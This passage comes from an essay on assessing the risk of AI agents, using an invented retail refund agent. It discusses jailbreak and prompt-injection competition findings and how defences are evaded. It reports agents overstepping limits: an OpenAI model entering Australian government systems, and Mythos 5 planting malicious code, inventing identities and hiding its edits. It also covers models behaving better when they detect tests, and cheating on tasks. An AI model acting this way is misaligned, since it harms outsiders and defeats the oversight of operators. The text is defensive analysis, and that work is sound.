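| The customer in the conversation | The customer, if there is another channel | A shorter wait | Money, or time spent disputing an error |
| The customer whose data the agent discloses | The retailer | A shorter wait, but only when they use the agent | Privacy, and possibly safety |
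| An outsider | The retailer | Nothing | Depends on what the agent can reach |

The employee can leave the job, but that is a drastic way to refuse a tool. Accepting a wage also doesn't show that somebody has agreed to a particular risk. Starr treated miners' whole wages as payment for danger, but Otway and Cohen objected that most of a wage pays for ordinary work. According to guides they consulted, hazards account for at most 10% of industrial pay. A retailer could give its employees a more realistic choice by letting them decline to approve a refund, or hand a case to a colleague, without a penalty.

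The table lists two customers because every disclosure involves two. If one John Smith opens a chat and the agent reads him the other John Smith's order, the person harmed is not in the conversation. He may always phone the staff instead of using the chat, or may not have contacted the retailer all year. The retailer can warn customers about the agent and offer them a human instead, but neither measure protects him when someone else uses the agent.

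His exposure may still be fair if he uses the agent on other occasions, since he then imposes the same kind of risk on others. But the risk may be very uneven. Suppose 5,000 of the 500,000 customers share their full name with another customer and suffer eight of the ten disclosures a year. Each has a yearly risk of 1 in 625, compared with about 1 in 250,000 for everyone else, although all customers get the same shorter wait. The agent would probably fail Hansson's test of fairness even though the average customer gains. Requiring the identity check only when an order belongs to one of these 5,000 customers would correct most of the imbalance while slowing very few conversations.

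### Moffatt v Air Canada

A customer who chooses to use a chatbot has not necessarily accepted the risk that it is wrong. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a claim for a fare refund. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that said the airline did not grant such requests after travel. Moffatt booked flights, applied on time and did not get the reduction.

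Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

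Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. As Business Law Today notes, the decision came from a tribunal rather than a court. The airline did not tell the tribunal what type of chatbot it used, so the case does not establish how much care a company must take with a language model.

Moffatt had also telephoned an employee on the day of the first booking. The employee gave the approximate bereavement fare, but there is no evidence that anyone mentioned the ban on later applications. Moffatt could have asked the employee about the error but had no reason to, because neither of them had noticed it.

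Moffatt kept a screenshot, argued the case without a lawyer, and got a decision 15 months after the booking. Few people would do this for £40. If half of the refund agent's 5,000 wrong refunds are too low, customers lose £100,000 a year. If only one in ten of those customers notices and complains, the retailer repays £10,000 and customers lose the other £90,000, unless the retailer looks for the errors itself.

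### The Medicare portal

Outsiders have even less chance to protect themselves. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, OpenAI was running the model in an internal training and evaluation environment, where its task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it entered non-public parts of a government system, ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

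The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of the access in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, 84 days after the event, when it emailed a publicly available address. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company should have handled its responsibilities better.

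Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

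Services Australia, which operates the portal, did not choose to take part in the test and could not refuse. Australians may eventually benefit from better models, but so broad a benefit could be used to justify almost any experiment. The direct harm appears to have been small, since OpenAI described the data as non-sensitive, but the agency lost the chance to investigate promptly and replace any credentials the model had read.

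Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible because criminals can use agents too, but it leaves outsiders paying to reduce a risk that AI companies create. The companies can reduce that risk themselves by keeping test agents off the internet or restricting the sites they can reach. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and it alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would support.

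### Product liability for software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer also stays responsible for defects in updates it controls. People can claim even if they neither bought nor used the product.

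The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for their work. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves support a claim, so the directive would not cover Moffatt's lost fare or the refund agent's disclosures. Victims of a disclosure may still have a claim under data protection law. The directive might cover a faulty update that corrupted customers' own data. Only people, not organisations, can claim, so it would not have helped an agency in Services Australia's position.

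### Which measures give people a choice

Notice alone does not make a risk voluntary. The message "you are talking to an AI" doesn't tell customers how often the AI makes mistakes or what happens to their data, and customers with no other channel can't act on the message anyway. Useful notice describes the main risks before the customer relies on the agent.

Letting customers go to a human instead of the agent also gives them a choice, if that option is realistic. If the agent answers in a minute and staff take two weeks, a customer who needs the refund to pay rent will use the agent regardless of the notice. If the notice is clear and staff respond in perhaps ten minutes, the retailer can reasonably treat the risk of a wrong refund as voluntary.

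The absent John Smith needs a different choice. The retailer could let customers lock their records, so that code blocks the agent from opening them even in somebody else's conversation. Staff would then handle those customers' refunds. The lock would matter most to people with a particular reason to hide their address, and they should not have to explain why they want it.

Compensating people after they are harmed does not make the risk voluntary, but it can make the arrangement fairer, because the party that takes the savings returns some of them to the people harmed. However, a payment cannot make an address secret again, and people who never learn that their address was disclosed cannot claim. Paying people beforehand is closer to a voluntary exchange. A customer who knows the risks and accepts a £5 discount to use the agent has chosen to take them, unless they need the £5 too badly to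 refuse.

Insurance changes who pays for harm, which helps victims if a faulty update causes a million pounds of losses that the retailer could not cover by itself. But it can weaken the retailer's reason to prevent harm if the premium stays the same however carefully the retailer works. Even if the premium for disclosures matched expected claims, the retailer would save £15,000 a year by omitting the identity check described in the ALARP example, and its customers would suffer the disclosures.

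## Adversarial users and failure frequencies

The refund agent's error rates apply to customers who want the correct refund. A fraudster will look for the rare message that produces a wrong one and send it repeatedly. Suppose one of the invented agent's million conversations a year accidentally ends in a £200 refund for a parcel that arrived. If somebody works out the cause and tells 1,000 people, each can claim up to the agent's limit of £500 per customer in 30 days. The loss could then rise from £200 a year to £500,000 a month without any change to the model.

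*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of manipulation. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do something its designer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody else tries to make the model act against the user's wishes, usually through text that the model reads while it works. A customer who talks the refund agent into an undeserved payment has jailbroken it. A marketplace seller who plants instructions in a product description is attempting a prompt injection.

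### Why a success rate per attempt is unstable

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A fraudster with a script could make 500 attempts in an afternoon.

However, the attempts are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one wording in 100 works, and works every time. An attacker who tries wordings at random has a 1% chance of success on each attempt until he finds one that works. If he then reuses it, his next 100 attempts will all succeed, whereas only about one would if attempts were independent.

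The same average could also arise if one attacker in 100 has a method that always works and the other 99 never succeed. A single attacker who tries 500 times then has only a 1% chance of success. But among 500 attackers, there is again a 99.3% chance that at least one has the method, and that person can share it with the rest. A measured rate of 1% is therefore of little use to the retailer unless it also knows who is trying, how often, and whether they share methods.

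### The dispute over attack probabilities

Risk analysts argued about this problem after the US Department of Homeland Security began to estimate the risk of terrorist attacks. A common formula multiplies three factors:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × loss

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They accepted that terrorists adapt, but proposed that analysts estimate probabilities for the current defences and re-estimate them when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and estimating probabilities for an engineered system. They also argued that numbers prevent misunderstandings. In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and the people who wrote it later turned out to have meant odds ranging from 20% to 80%.

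Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that a defender's risk estimate can change which attack occurs. If attackers avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, the ranking will be wrong. But if they are unsure what will work and choose the attack that the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will correctly predict their choice.

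Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. A conventional analysis predicts plan B and defends only against that. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. The average number of lives saved is then

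Defending against B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Defending against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The conventional analysis leads to choosing the worse defence because it leaves out what the attacker may learn. A fraudster can learn about a refund agent for the price of a cheap order.

Records of past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox imagine records in which the more effective of two types of attack has the lower overall success rate. The first type succeeded 46% of the time and the second only 11%, because skilled attackers had mostly used the first. Skilled attackers succeeded 50% of the time with the first type and 91% with the second, and unskilled attackers also did twice as well with the second. Strengthening the defence against the first type would push both groups towards the second, which works better for them.

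Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot account for things terrorists know but analysts do not. Their answer seems right for a new kind of attack. The approach of Ezell and colleagues works better for familiar refund fraud than for terrorism, because a retailer sees many attempts and can revise its estimates every week. The retailer could still lose a lot in the week a new trick spreads.

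### Modelling the attacker

Game theory models the attacker as someone who makes choices. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) lists objections to classical game theory: it usually assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and has unlimited ability to calculate, and it tends to recommend expensive defences because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible.

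Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, models the problem only from the defender's point of view. The analyst assigns probabilities to the attacker's goals, resources, beliefs and way of making decisions, then works out what each possible attacker would do. This gives a probability for each attack, which the defender uses to choose the best response. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) applies the method to attackers who can observe the defences before they act, as a customer of the refund agent can.

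In an invented example, 1,000 people consider making a false £200 damage claim against a retailer. Half of them value their time and trouble at £10 and half at £50, and each makes one claim if the expected gain exceeds that amount. When 30% of false claims succeed, the expected gain is £60, so all 1,000 people claim and the retailer loses £60,000. A better check on photographs reduces the success rate to 10% and the expected gain to £20. Only the £10 group still claims, so the loss falls to £10,000. An analyst who assumed there would still be 1,000 claims would have missed the deterrent effect and predicted a loss of £20,000.

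But suppose that false claims for lost parcels succeed 27% of the time, with an expected gain of £54 each. All 1,000 people would switch to those claims, and the loss would fall only to £54,000. The retailer would foresee this only if it had considered lost-parcel claims. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) compared several methods using the example of screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that estimating what attackers will do is a complex judgement, especially when attackers adapt, and that modelling the attacker's choices helps break it into parts. Such modelling is useful for comparing defences against known kinds of fraud, but it does not give a reliable failure rate for an agent whose weaknesses nobody has identified.

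### What large-scale attacks on agents found

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts in 44 simulated settings, of which more than 62,000, or roughly one in 29, succeeded. Participants made every model break its rules in every type of task tested. Attacks hidden in data that the agent read succeeded in 27% of sessions, compared with 6% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

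The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them. With one attempt per task, the attacks broke the rules in 20% to 60% of tasks, depending on the model. After ten attempts, the share approached 100% for most models. These figures assume an attacker who already has a collection of attacks that have worked, which is realistic once people share them. Attacks also often transferred between models, particularly those from the same developer, so a retailer that switches between related models to escape an attack may gain little.

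A second competition used 13 models from late 2025 or earlier. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 34 for a 95% chance of at least one success against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 600 against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who can automate attempts could make 600 without much difficulty.

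In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to find urgent emails marked a message about a contract deadline as read, then gave the user an ordinary summary that left it out. Users can't be relied on to report such attacks.

Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants did not run out of attacks. Their success rate also did not rise as they learned, which appears to count against the argument that learning makes the rate unstable. However, participants could move to a new scenario or model after each success, while a fraudster would keep attacking the same one.

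Dziemian and colleagues warn that their rates are not frequencies of real attacks. Participants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But they could not adapt an attack over several turns of the same conversation. Later versions of the models may also resist attacks better.

Defences often perform much better in their developers' tests than against attackers who study them. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that relied on changing the prompt, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The higher figure is not a rate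 per attempt, because the search could make many revisions, but it is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defence that adds a separate safety judgement before an agent acts, informed by a plain-text description of the agent's tools. On benchmark attacks, it reduced the average success rate of prompt injection from 25.6% to 2.5%. That would stop most casual attempts. But even if the 2.5% held against attackers who adapt, which the earlier results make doubtful, 100 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

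In the same work, one small model refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of the same requests as an agent with tools. A chatbot's test results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave.

### Rating attackers instead of counting attacks

Established security standards mostly describe the attacker a system should withstand, or the effort an attack requires, rather than attack frequencies. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, uses four security levels.

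| Security level | Attacker that the system should withstand | Invented equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who misuses it casually or by accident | A customer who claims twice by mistake |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | A customer who copies a trick from a forum |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to the system and moderate motivation | A fraud ring that studies the agent for weeks |
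| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation | A group that breaks into the model's vendor |

The owner divides the plant into zones and sets a target level for each. The retailer could similarly set level 2 for the agent's conversations and level 3 for the service that pays out money.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, includes a measure of how difficult an attack is, called attack potential. Evaluators assign points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, product access and equipment an attack requires. In the widely used version 3.1 of the method, a product counts as resistant to the weakest class of attacker if a successful attack requires at least 10 points, and to the strongest class if it requires at least 25.

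If a customer with no special skill or equipment can talk the refund agent into a false payment within a day, the attack scores zero on every factor. An attack that takes an expert a month scores 4 for time and 6 for expertise, which just reaches 10. Once the expert publishes it, any customer can repeat it in minutes, and the repeat scores zero. Smart card evaluators therefore score the discovery of an attack separately from its later use. For an AI agent, the score for later use probably matters more, because copying a message is easier than copying a laboratory attack on a chip.

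Under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, engineers rate an attack's feasibility as high, medium, low or very low. They may derive the rating from the same kind of points. They then combine it with the severity of the attack's effects on safety, finances, operation and privacy. The result resembles a risk matrix with feasibility in place of likelihood and has some of the same weaknesses.

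These ratings have an advantage over frequencies, since an attack can be easy even if nobody has tried it yet. But testers can only show that an attack is easy. If they fail to break an agent in a month, a better attacker may still do it in an hour. Automated searches such as those of Nasr and colleagues also reduce the expertise an attacker needs, so a rating may become outdated even if the agent does not change. It would be unwise to give a language model a high rating on the evidence so far.

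### A criterion that assumes the model is compromised

The retailer can avoid rating the model by assuming that an attacker already controls it. The retailer then treats every word and tool call as the attacker's choice and asks how much damage is possible before something outside the model stops it. Brown and Cox recommend a similar change of emphasis for infrastructure, from guessing where attackers will strike to making systems that withstand attacks or recover quickly from them. The approach is also practical because limiting losses does not require a complete list of the ways people could misuse an AI system, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list these systematically.

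For the refund agent, an invented criterion could be that a compromised model must not be able to

- cost the retailer more than £500 per customer account in 30 days
- cost it more than £200,000 across all copies before somebody stops them
- reveal one customer's orders to another
- make any other change that staff can't reverse within a day.

The payment service already enforces the £500 limit, and code that takes the customer number from the login keeps the agent out of other people's orders. The retailer should also allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and only up to the amount paid. An attacker who has stolen a customer's login could then trigger a refund but couldn't collect it. Cancelling a replacement parcel can be reversed if the warehouse waits a day before returning the item to stock.

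The existing cap of £20,000 an hour across all copies is too loose. The agent normally pays £5,000 an hour, so an attacker could take another £15,000 every hour, or £360,000 a day, without exceeding the cap. A daily cap of £180,000, compared with normal payments of £120,000 a day, would meet the criterion if staff notice the attack within a day. If nobody checked the payments over a weekend, the loss could reach £360,000 and exceed the limit.

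The retailer could therefore hold every refund for 24 hours before paying it, and have staff check a sample every day, including weekends. Staff could then cancel a day's false refunds before the retailer loses any money. Customers would wait a day longer for their money but would learn the decision as soon as they do now.

| What the attacker controls | Main limits outside the model | Largest loss to the retailer (invented figures) |
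|---|---|---|
| One account | £500 per customer in 30 days | £500 |
| 1,000 accounts with real orders | The same, plus the hold and daily checks | £500,000 in 30 days if the checks never find anything |
| Every copy of the agent | £180,000 a day, plus the hold and daily checks | £180,000 for each day that nobody notices |

In the second row, the attackers would stay well below the daily cap, so the result depends on the checks.

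The criterion is hardest to meet for messages. A compromised model could tell an honest customer to phone a fake helpline and read out her card number. She would bear the loss, and a cap on refunds would not limit it. Code can remove links and phone numbers from the agent's replies and send the customer a separate statement of every payment, taken from the payment record. These measures make deception harder but do not prevent it. For very sensitive topics, the retailer could let the model choose only from replies that staff have written.

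The approach also weakens as an agent gains more general tools. If a coding agent can run any command and reach any website, nobody can justify a low estimate of the harm an attacker could do with it. Its owner would have to isolate it, remove its credentials, or accept that it fails the criterion.

### What remains probabilistic

Daily checks still find attacks only with a certain probability, but the retailer chooses that probability. Suppose a program the agent cannot reach randomly selects 50 of about 2,700 refunds a day for staff to check, so each refund has a 1 in 54 chance of selection. An attacker who claims £200 at a time will get about £11,000 on average before staff check one of the false refunds, whether he makes ten claims a day or one a week. There is a 5% chance that he will get more than about £32,000. If the chance of selection is proportional to the refund's value, the average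 falls to about £2,400. The attacker can't improve his odds by studying past checks, because each selection is random.

The limits may also fail. A payment service could apply the £500 limit to each card instead of each customer, and an attacker would look for that kind of mistake. When engineers test the limits, they should assume the model is hostile and try calls it would never make in ordinary use.

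The model's resistance to manipulation still affects how many attacks succeed and how many people attempt them. If two models can do the same damage when compromised, the retailer should prefer the one that is harder to manipulate, because its staff will have fewer false refunds to cancel. The frequency of accidental errors is also still useful, and the retailer can keep comparing it with its staff's record. The limits on losses apply to attacks, to accidental errors, and to an agent that oversteps without any attacker.

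Reviewers will have to tell accidents from attacks. The agent makes 5,000 wrong refunds by accident each year, or about 14 a day, so a random sample will include one about every four days. If reviewers mistake the first fraudulent refund they see for another accident, the attacker can expect to get about 54 more before reviewers see the next one.

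## Why past failure rates may not predict later ones

An agent's failure rate can change even when nobody is attacking it. The rate in past conversations predicts the rate in future ones only if the system stays the same, the tests resemble real use, and the people counting failures know which ones to look for. All three conditions are often in doubt for AI agents.

### When the system changes

Suppose the vendor of the refund agent's model releases a new version, and the retailer tests it on 1,000 past requests. The old version got five wrong and the new one gets four wrong, but those four may be different requests. Staff have learnt where the old version goes wrong and check those cases, while nobody yet checks the cases where the new version goes wrong. More mistakes could therefore reach customers even though the new version makes fewer.

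A more capable model can also be worse on a particular hazard. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without being asked more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people install. An assessor who had relied on an earlier model's rate would have underestimated this hazard.

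Decisions to accept a risk can go out of date too. AISI used to let models reach the open internet while it tested their hacking ability. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says AISI had judged this acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

An agent's results can vary even when its version has not changed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned off the deliberate randomness in models' answers wherever the developer allowed it, and results still differed between runs. They point to causes such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are. A retailer that rents its model cannot control this, so it should spread its tests over busy and quiet hours.

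A change doesn't necessarily invalidate all the earlier evidence. If the retailer replaces the model but leaves the payment service alone, its earlier tests of the £200 refund limit are still valid. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models performed well when tools returned data in a different format, but were more sensitive to reworded instructions. This suggests that a rewritten prompt needs more retesting than a reformatted database, although their experiments covered only some of the changes an agent may encounter.

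### Accuracy improved faster than reliability

The same Princeton study is the most direct evidence on whether better models are also more dependable. It tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24. Agents looked less accurate and more overconfident on the full set, partly because faulty answer keys marked correct work as wrong.

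Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. They also tried five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were after finishing. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80% of tasks, and another completes every task 80% of the time. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.36. A company could give staff the tasks that the first agent fails, but it couldn't do the same for the second, which may fail at any task.

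Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models find more ways to do the same task.

Newer models estimated their success rates better, but did not reliably get better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. On GAIA, some of the newest models got worse at this. An agent may therefore correctly estimate that it fails in one case in five but be unable to identify which cases to hand over. This is a problem for any plan that relies on the refund agent to ask for help when it is unsure.

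Reliability should be measured separately even when an agent is very accurate. High accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. At an average accuracy of 99%, for example, the consistency score cannot fall below 0.96. But the refund agent already gets 99.5% of refunds right, and whether it is acceptable still depends on the rare failures.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare, severe failures. They treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint and score it as

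Safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score averages severity across tasks, so an agent that commits violations of severity 0.25 in 4% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that commits violations of severity 1 in 1%. The retailer would still need to count disclosures separately. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

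The study used only one software set-up per benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective, and that removing randomness may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. The airline tasks gave only 130 ordinary runs per model. Even if those runs were independent and none failed, the true failure rate could still be about 2%. The study can help compare how steady models are, but it can't show whether an agent discloses data less than once in 100,000 conversations.

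### When the model recognises the test

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that observing a model in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere. One reason is that the model may detect that it is in a laboratory and behave differently there.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, reports that the training cut the covert action rate of OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being evaluated. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the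 improvement.

Awareness of this kind can distort a failure rate badly. Suppose the refund agent recognises 90% of test conversations and always checks the customer's identity in those. In the rest, and with real customers, it skips the check once in 100 conversations. The tests will then show

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

If a retailer's agent skips a check in one of every 1,000 test conversations but one of every 100 real ones, running more of the same tests would only measure the test rate more precisely. The retailer should compare test results with logs of real conversations and investigate any sign that the agent behaves better in tests.

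Tests can also overstate a model's failure rate, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it knew real people were involved. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* describes tests in which instructions told Anthropic's models they were in an offline simulation, but the models reached the live internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

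Evaluators also have to decide how to score a model that cheats. In June 2026, METR reported that one model's score depended on how METR counted cheating. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and another 20 by finding the answer file. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 75% if the evaluator drops those 20 tasks. The evaluator can't tell from any of these figures how many of the 20 the agent could have solved without the file.

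### A hazard that testers had not expected

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, where agents had to solve a hacking challenge. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

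AISI had not expected agents to use their internet access this way, so it had no monitoring designed to catch it during the tests. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring flagged it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

The 8% failure rate (10 of 122 runs) does not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside its scope, but some agents given correct instructions also did so. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, also warns against applying the figure to commercial products.

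The 8% also depends on which models AISI happened to test most.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Even the 21% is hard to interpret, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

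The tests do establish that the hazard exists, since one case is enough to show that. The refund agent has no internet access, but it could deceive the people it can reach. For example, if a customer failed the identity check, the agent might tell staff that the customer had passed so that it could finish the refund. The retailer's yearly count of wrong refunds and disclosures has no category for such deception.

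### Counting control incidents

A new category may help companies record such events. On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), a control incident is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or on human oversight. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

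An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Suppose the refund agent splits a £300 refund into two £150 payments to get around the £200 limit. If the agent does this on its own initiative, the split could be a control incident, or a near miss if code blocks the second payment. If a customer talked the agent into it, the split isn't a control incident. Refunding the wrong amount after misreading an order probably isn't one either, because the agent stays within its limits.

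The definition gives companies a common event to count, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs. The TechRadar article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says that four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, while its author counted more than 80. Neither figure comes with a number of runs, and the difference between them shows how much the count depends on who is counting.

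The author also objects that the definition leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, and that the practices are not written for outside organisations that an agent harms. Leaving out prompt injection makes sense for studying why agents overstep, but a retailer may not know for weeks whether an attacker was involved, so it should record every breach of a limit and classify the cause later. Eurasia Review recommends recording the agent's assignment, what it did beyond it, how this was detected and who was affected, and relying on tool logs instead of the agent's own explanation.

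### Stating what prior belief must carry

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from research on software reliability, requires an assessor to state how much of a safety claim rests on belief formed before testing. The assessor can give a single statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million", instead of describing that belief in full. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of belief that fits the statement.

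Let *b* be the limit the agent must meet, ε a lower rate, θ the prior confidence that the true rate is at most ε, and *n* the number of test conversations without a failure. In the worst case, the favourable belief sits exactly at ε and all the rest sits just above *b*, where clean tests do least to rule it out. The confidence that the agent meets the limit is then at least

θe^(−*n*ε) ÷ [θe^(−*n*ε) + (1 − θ)e^(−*nb*)]

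Suppose the retailer's limit is one disclosure per 100,000 conversations and its prior belief concerns a rate of one in a million.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one in a million | Clean conversations needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 571,000 |

No amount of testing would be enough without prior confidence, because the true failure rate could be just above the limit. The earlier figure of 300,000 conversations is based instead on how often an agent exactly at the limit would pass by luck.

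The table makes it tempting to assume a high prior, so the retailer must justify that prior with evidence other than the tests. It can cite the specification and an independent review for a few lines of guard code, but it has much less evidence of this kind for a language model.

Some evidence about the old version can also carry over to the new one if there is prior reason to believe the update made it no worse. If the retailer is 95% confident that the old version met the limit and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, it can be at least 85% confident in the new version (95 + 90 − 100), whether or not the two beliefs are independent. But if it starts at 95%, updates the agent every week and is 99% confident each time that the new version is no worse, this minimum falls to 43% after a year without new evidence.

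The method still assumes that test conversations are independent, that they resemble real ones, and that the failure rate stays constant between updates. If a model behaved better in tests than in real use, the method would underestimate the failure rate, as a simpler calculation would.

### Constraints instead of probabilities

The engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, even when each part works correctly. Analysts use it to derive constraints on what the system may do, without estimating how often anything fails.

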